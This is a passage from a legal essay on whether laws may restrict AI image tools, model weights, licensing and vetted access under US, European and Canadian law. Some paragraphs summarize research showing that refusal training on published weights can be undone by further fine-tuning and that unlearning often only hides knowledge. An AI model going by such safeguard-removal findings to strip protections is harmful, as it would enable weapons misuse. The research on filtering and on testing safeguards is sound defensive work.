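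*Sharpe* would be much less help to somebody who makes a nude picture of a classmate and never shows it to anyone, even though he could argue that the image was private and that he made it himself. The Court allowed its exceptions because the material posed little risk to children, but this picture uses a real child's face. It is also doubtful that he made it "alone" if a company's model generated it on the company's servers.

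### Creation as a harm in European law

The European Convention gives Minnesota's argument about creation more support than American law does. *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013) concerned a man who hid a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. Her mother found the film and destroyed it before anyone saw it. The Strasbourg Court still held that Sweden had violated the girl's right to private life, because Swedish law gave her no remedy against him. A state may therefore have a duty to protect people from intimate images that nobody ever shares. But the Court required Sweden to provide a remedy against the stepfather, not to ban small cameras.

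A European court would also have to protect satire. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an artist had painted public figures, including a politician, naked and in sexual positions, with faces taken from newspaper photographs. Austrian courts banned an artists' association from exhibiting the painting. The Strasbourg Court held by four votes to three that the ban violated freedom of expression, because nobody could take the scene for reality. Minnesota's law would probably not cover that painting, since it applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the body part is real. The law might cover the sumo wrestlers if Grok drew them realistically enough. The state says that its definition exempts all parody, but a viewer could understand that the image is a joke and still believe that Pritzker's chest looks the way it is drawn.

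British and EU lawmakers have also regulated the tools themselves, with narrower rules. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse images. In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok, the government said it would also ban supplying tools designed to make nude images of people without their consent. It defended both bans in human rights memoranda as compatible with the Convention. Like Charter Statements in Canada, these memoranda present the government's case and do not bind a court. But the bans are easier to defend because they apply only to tools designed for these purposes, so a general image editor is not unlawful just because someone misuses it. This also leaves a gap for general editors such as Grok Imagine.

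In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until December 2 to comply. The ban covers tools built for the purpose and general tools that a company puts on the market without reasonable safeguards. A company whose good filter occasionally fails therefore has a defense that it lacks under Minnesota's law. The ban also allows intimate images of adults who consent to them.

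The EU ban would probably survive review under Article 52(1) of the Charter because it protects people's dignity and private life and leaves general tools available for other uses. A company could still object that "reasonable" safeguards are hard to define in advance, particularly if regulators judge them by the images that got through. Whether that objection succeeds would depend on tests of the filter, including how often it refuses a holiday photograph or a medical illustration.

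## Can the law restrict what a model is able to do, or who may have it?

The EU's ban on nudification tools leaves a general image model on the market if its developer adds reasonable safeguards. Some lawmakers would go further and control the model itself, because safeguards can fail and some outputs could do far more damage than a fake photograph. They have four main options:

- **Leaving knowledge out.** Developers must keep dangerous material out of the training data, or remove the knowledge after training.
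- **Licensing.** A regulator must approve a model before its developer may release it.
- **Banning the publication of weights.** The developer may run the model on its own computers but may not let others download it.
- **Vetted access.** Only people who have passed a check may use the model, or its most dangerous abilities.

Unlike a filter, which responds to a user's request, these measures take effect before anyone asks anything, and they affect everyone who later uses the model. They are also harder to notice. A nurse knows when a filter refuses her question and can complain. If the model never learned the relevant pharmacology, it may give her a poor answer, and she will have no reason to suspect that a law is the cause.

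In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a large model if it created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful models, then dropped them four months later. Those controls exempted published weights, so the government never had to defend a ban on publication in court.

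### Is computer code speech?

American courts began to consider such bans in the 1990s, when the government controlled the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as a munition and told him he needed a license to publish it, even as instructions in English.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the First Amendment protected Bernstein's source code, the human-readable text of a program. They reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe, can control a computer directly. The majority answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. The dissenting judge thought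 that most people who obtain encryption software want to hide their messages and have no interest in reading the code.

The opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the dispute ended before they ruled (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). But other courts adopted much of its reasoning.

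In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a license for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. The court would consider what the code does only when examining the government's reasons for the restriction, and the government would then have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural".

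A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order to remove a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that code can be speech. But they reasoned that, unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook reads it and acts, this program could unlock a film at the click of a mouse, and anyone in the world could download it. Because the law targeted that function, regardless of what the program might also convey to a reader, the court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

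In February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, made it harder to claim free-speech protection for code. New Jersey forbids people to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a company, argued that its files were speech. The court observed that code runs everything from self-driving cars to home appliances, and suggested that writing purely functional code may be no more expressive than building a car engine. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), an article by the gun-control group Everytown Law, which welcomed the ruling, reports that the court rejected a comparison between code and musical scores. The court required the company to show that its code was used, or intended to be used, for expression, and the company's complaint had not shown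 this.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling also helps technology companies, because the court accepted that some code qualifies for protection. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

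### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They doubt that courts will protect a model's weights, because nobody discusses a model number by number and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer executes, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*.

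That overstates the precedent. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. The Second Circuit thought that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English.

Rozenshtein gives better support for their conclusion about weights. He points out that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its weights, and has to run it or analyze it with other software. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make handing it over speech.

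According to Everytown Law, the considerations the Third Circuit listed include the technical nature of the code, its purpose, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates. These mostly support the same conclusion. A company that publishes weights so that people can run a chatbot would have trouble showing that the weights themselves convey anything. A scientist who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check an experiment would have a better claim, much like Bernstein's.

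Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that the First Amendment does not protect speech that a speaker does not know he has said. A developer that publishes weights cannot know what they will generate on a stranger's computer. Vanderbilt University professors Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam take the opposite view. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, they argue that the First Amendment covers algorithms that craft content, and that the level of protection depends on the context.

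The comparison with padlocks and DVD software has a weakness, because a language model's function is to generate language. A ban on weights that can be used to generate instructions for making a pathogen applies because of the content of those instructions. Even a judge who considers weights purely functional would have to ask whether the state is using a rule about files to control what people can read.

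Rozenshtein accepts part of this point. The government could not ban a video game just because nobody can read the file on the disc, since players have a right to the game. People may likewise have a right to use a model. He thinks this right rarely extends to the weights, because most people use models on a company's servers. But a doctor who is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company needs a model that runs on her own machine, and a researcher who studies how models store facts needs the weights themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though paper and ink are not speech. A court could similarly protect access to weights as something people need to speak or learn.

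### Publication bans and the Pentagon Papers

If the First Amendment covers weights, a rule that stops their release is a prior restraint. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because a restraint keeps the public from ever seeing what the state has suppressed.

In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and courts have since treated his phrase as the test.

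The government met that standard once, in a trial court. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would end everyone's rights. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

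Mark and Scher conclude that it would be hard to classify AI research as secret. Doing so would bar scientists from publishing their findings, so the government would probably have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. The government had direct evidence of the destruction hydrogen bombs cause, but Mark and Scher note that AI had not yet caused anything comparable.

### Licenses and the Freedman safeguards

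They think a licensing system for models would fare better, because courts allow some licenses for expression if the procedure is fair. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out three safeguards, which the Ninth Circuit later summarized:

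1. The restraint may last only for a short, specified period.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the expression, and must bear the burden of proof.

The encryption rules in Bernstein's case failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application, but could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court.

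Mark and Scher argue that an AI regulator could satisfy these requirements if it had clear standards and decided promptly. They also argue that safety tests target dangerous conduct, such as a model's attempts to gain power, rather than opinions.

Part of their proposal conflicts with the third safeguard. They take as models aircraft certification and drug approval, where a company has to show that its product is safe. Under *Freedman*, the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, so a model whose safety is unknown could be released, while the certification approach would keep it off the market. The government could try to avoid *Freedman*, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. A license that depended only on how well a company protects its weights from theft might qualify, but one that depended on what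 a model can explain about viruses probably would not.

Fair procedure also does not give the regulator a valid reason to refuse a license. Maryland could ban obscene films with or without a board of censors, and *Freedman* governed how the state identified them. An AI regulator that followed fair procedure would still need to show that the state may suppress the model.

Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 ruling that upheld the ban on material support for terrorist groups. The Court applied the ban to people who wanted to teach two such groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. It did not require proof that either group planned an imminent attack, which supports restrictions based on a future risk. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only speech coordinated with the groups and left people free to speak independently, and a developer that publishes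 a model's weights for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists.

The comparison between licensing and secrecy is still persuasive. A regulator that examines finished models leaves scientists free to publish papers and criticize its decisions, while a secrecy rule would suppress the papers.

### TikTok v. Garland

The government has a more recent precedent on national security. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose the American services that distribute and host it. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

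The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. The government feared that China could obtain data about American users, and that fear did not depend on what anyone posted. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction, even though China might not yet have used TikTok's data in this way.

An AI law would receive this deference if it addressed a similar danger, for example by requiring developers to protect their weights from foreign spies. The precedent is weaker support for a ban on releasing dangerous weights. The Court emphasized that its ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control over the app, whereas many AI developers are American. Such a ban would also be concerned with content if the government's reason for it was fear of what a model will tell people.

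### How durable is missing knowledge?

A milder measure invalidates a ban only if it works about as well, so the evidence on training data matters under all three tests. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but once the weights are public, anyone can undo the refusals with further training, often cheaply.

Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. In an experiment described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, before training a model, then trained the model further on such text, as an attacker might. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, on 300 million tokens. The filtering did not reduce its general abilities.

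Removing knowledge after training has been less reliable. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested several removal methods by retraining the treated models on some of the removed facts, then asking about others. The models recovered about 88 percent of their original accuracy, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Newer methods are more precise. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to make models worse at medicine without making them worse at related subjects. Removing individual tokens from the training data harmed those other subjects less than removing whole documents. The largest filtered model was about as weak in medicine as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

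These results affect the necessity test in two ways. A developer could offer to publish the weights of a filtered model, and a state that banned all publication would have to explain why that was not enough. The state could answer that a filtered model can still use dangerous material if the user supplies it, and that researchers have mainly measured what models know about biology, which is only a proxy for whether they could help someone build a weapon. A law that required filtering would burden legitimate users. If the same facts serve vaccine research and weapons development, removing them makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers too.

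### One model in two versions

Vetted access could keep those facts available to the people who need them. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on November 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

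A vaccine laboratory can therefore get answers that an anonymous user cannot. A developer challenging a duty to delete biological knowledge could cite this release as a less restrictive alternative already in use. The government would then have to show that vetting admits too many dangerous people, or that the safeguards on the public version fail too often.

Anthropic chose this arrangement, which shows only that one company considered it workable. A legislature cannot assume that every developer could afford it. The arrangement also does not replace open weights, because Anthropic controls both versions and can withdraw access.

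A state that required vetting would have to justify the vetting itself. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people send in a card before they could receive communist propaganda. Making people apply to the government before they could ask certain questions would be more intrusive. A student or freelance journalist might have no organization to apply through. The law would be easier to defend if it limited vetting to a few dangerous abilities, kept no record of what approved users asked, and let rejected applicants appeal.

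### Release bans in Europe and Canada

The EU does not require a general license before a company releases a model. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine developers. Under the AI Act, it may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept a developer's promise to fix the problem and make that promise binding.

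These steps help the Commission meet the necessity test, because they let it try a milder measure first. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. A recall has little effect on weights people have already downloaded.

A developer could rely on several rights in the EU Charter. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, though the Court of Justice lets lawmakers limit it quite broadly. Article 13 protects scientific research and academic freedom. In 2020 the Court held that Hungary had violated Article 13 by passing a law that forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. A ban that kept university researchers from examining a model would need stronger reasons than a ban that only reduced a company's sales. The AI Act reduces the conflict with research freedom by exempting models developed solely for scientific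 research.

The European Convention does not forbid prior restraints, but the Strasbourg Court examines them with great care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), English courts had barred newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The Strasbourg Court accepted the ban until the book was published in the United States, but found it unnecessary afterward because the information was no longer secret. A state that banned one company's weights would face the same objection if people could already download an equally capable model from abroad.

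The Canadian Charter contains no general right to run a business, so a developer would rely on section 2(b). The Alberta judge in the Clearview case thought an automated step could deserve protection if it was part of a process that conveys meaning. Publishing weights is arguably such a step. If a Canadian court agreed, the government would have to justify the ban under the Oakes test.

### A ban on weights that help make biological weapons

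Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model that gives "substantial help" in making biological weapons. A regulator tests each large model after trying to remove its safeguards. It refuses permission to publish only if people with the model get much further in a harmless laboratory exercise than people using only the internet and existing models. It has 60 days to decide, and the developer can then go to court. The developer may still run the model for customers, with filters.

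The comparison with existing tools is essential because it measures what the release would add. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its staff tried to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology. They found that this copy might be slightly more capable than open models already available. Under the imagined law, that finding would probably have led to approval.

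All three tests would consider the alternatives:

| Alternative | What lawful users keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Punish people who misuse the model | Everything | Usually comes too late |
| Allow weights trained without the dangerous material | Most uses, on their own computers | Users can supply the missing material |
| Give the full weights to vetted researchers | Research on the model | Someone could leak or steal them |

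**United States.** If a court decides that weights are not speech and that the ban does not burden users' rights, the law needs only a rational basis and would survive. If the First Amendment applies and the court considers the ban content-neutral, it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, partly because of the TikTok ruling. But "substantial help" refers to what the model can tell people, so a challenger would have a good argument for strict scrutiny. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest, so the outcome under strict scrutiny would depend on whether filtered weights would protect the public as well as a ban and whether the tests proved a danger or only suggested one. If a judge applied the Pentagon Papers standard, the government would probably lose without evidence that publication was almost certain to cause a disaster soon.

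**Canada.** The objective is pressing, and keeping the weights private could plausibly reduce the risk. At the minimal impairment stage, the government could point out that the ban covers few models and leaves people free to use them online. The government should also let developers publish a filtered version. A court might accept a reasoned apprehension of harm, because no ethical experiment can show whether a model would enable an attack. But the government can measure how much the model helps people in a harmless exercise, and it would have little excuse for not doing this.

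In Europe, the ban aims to protect public safety, and the state has a duty to protect life. The statute should define "substantial help" precisely enough for a developer to predict the result. The courts would ask whether parliament had compared the ban with filtered weights, and whether researchers could still study the model. The European Court of Human Rights and the EU Court of Justice would probably both uphold a ban with these features, at least until a comparable model became freely available.

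### Catastrophic but uncertain harm

In all three systems, a judge would have to decide how much evidence is enough when the harm could be enormous but nobody knows how likely it is. EU law has addressed this question most directly, through the precautionary principle. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed, fearing it would create resistant bacteria in people, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The court held that the EU did not have to wait for proof but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. It also needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed.

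The best argument for precaution is that a state can later lift a mistaken delay, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. The fear looks exaggerated today, but the delay did little harm. And if a state requires proof that a model can cause a pandemic before restricting it, the proof may not come until the model has caused one.

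The best argument against precaution is that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any restriction. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the average is one death a year. A government that cannot tell these cases apart can pick the figure that supports its law, and a judge may have no way to check it. Alexy's weight formula doesn't solve this problem, because it gives one ruined life and a million deaths the same top score for seriousness.

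A restriction can also lead to deaths, because the same model might help a small laboratory design a vaccine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. He still supports special precautions against catastrophes, if lawmakers also consider the downsides of those precautions.

Officials can misjudge both sides of that comparison. In Bernstein's case, the government warned that encryption would help terrorists and drug smugglers. Criminals do use encryption, but it also protects everyone who pays a bill online. The Ninth Circuit already recognized in 1999 that secure encryption could help ordinary people recover some of their privacy.

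A court can take catastrophic risks seriously and still require the state to describe specifically how the model could lead to the harm, and to show by testing that the model makes some step in that process easier than existing tools do. A claim that the model might be dangerous in ways the state cannot describe would not be enough. If the tests would reveal dangerous information, a judge can examine them in private with independent experts.

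The required evidence could also depend on how long the restriction lasts. A judge might accept early, incomplete tests for a six-month delay, since the developer loses only time, but demand much more for a permanent ban. A law upheld on early tests should expire unless the state renews it with new evidence. If the state has run no further tests by then, it is partly responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and a court should count that against the state.
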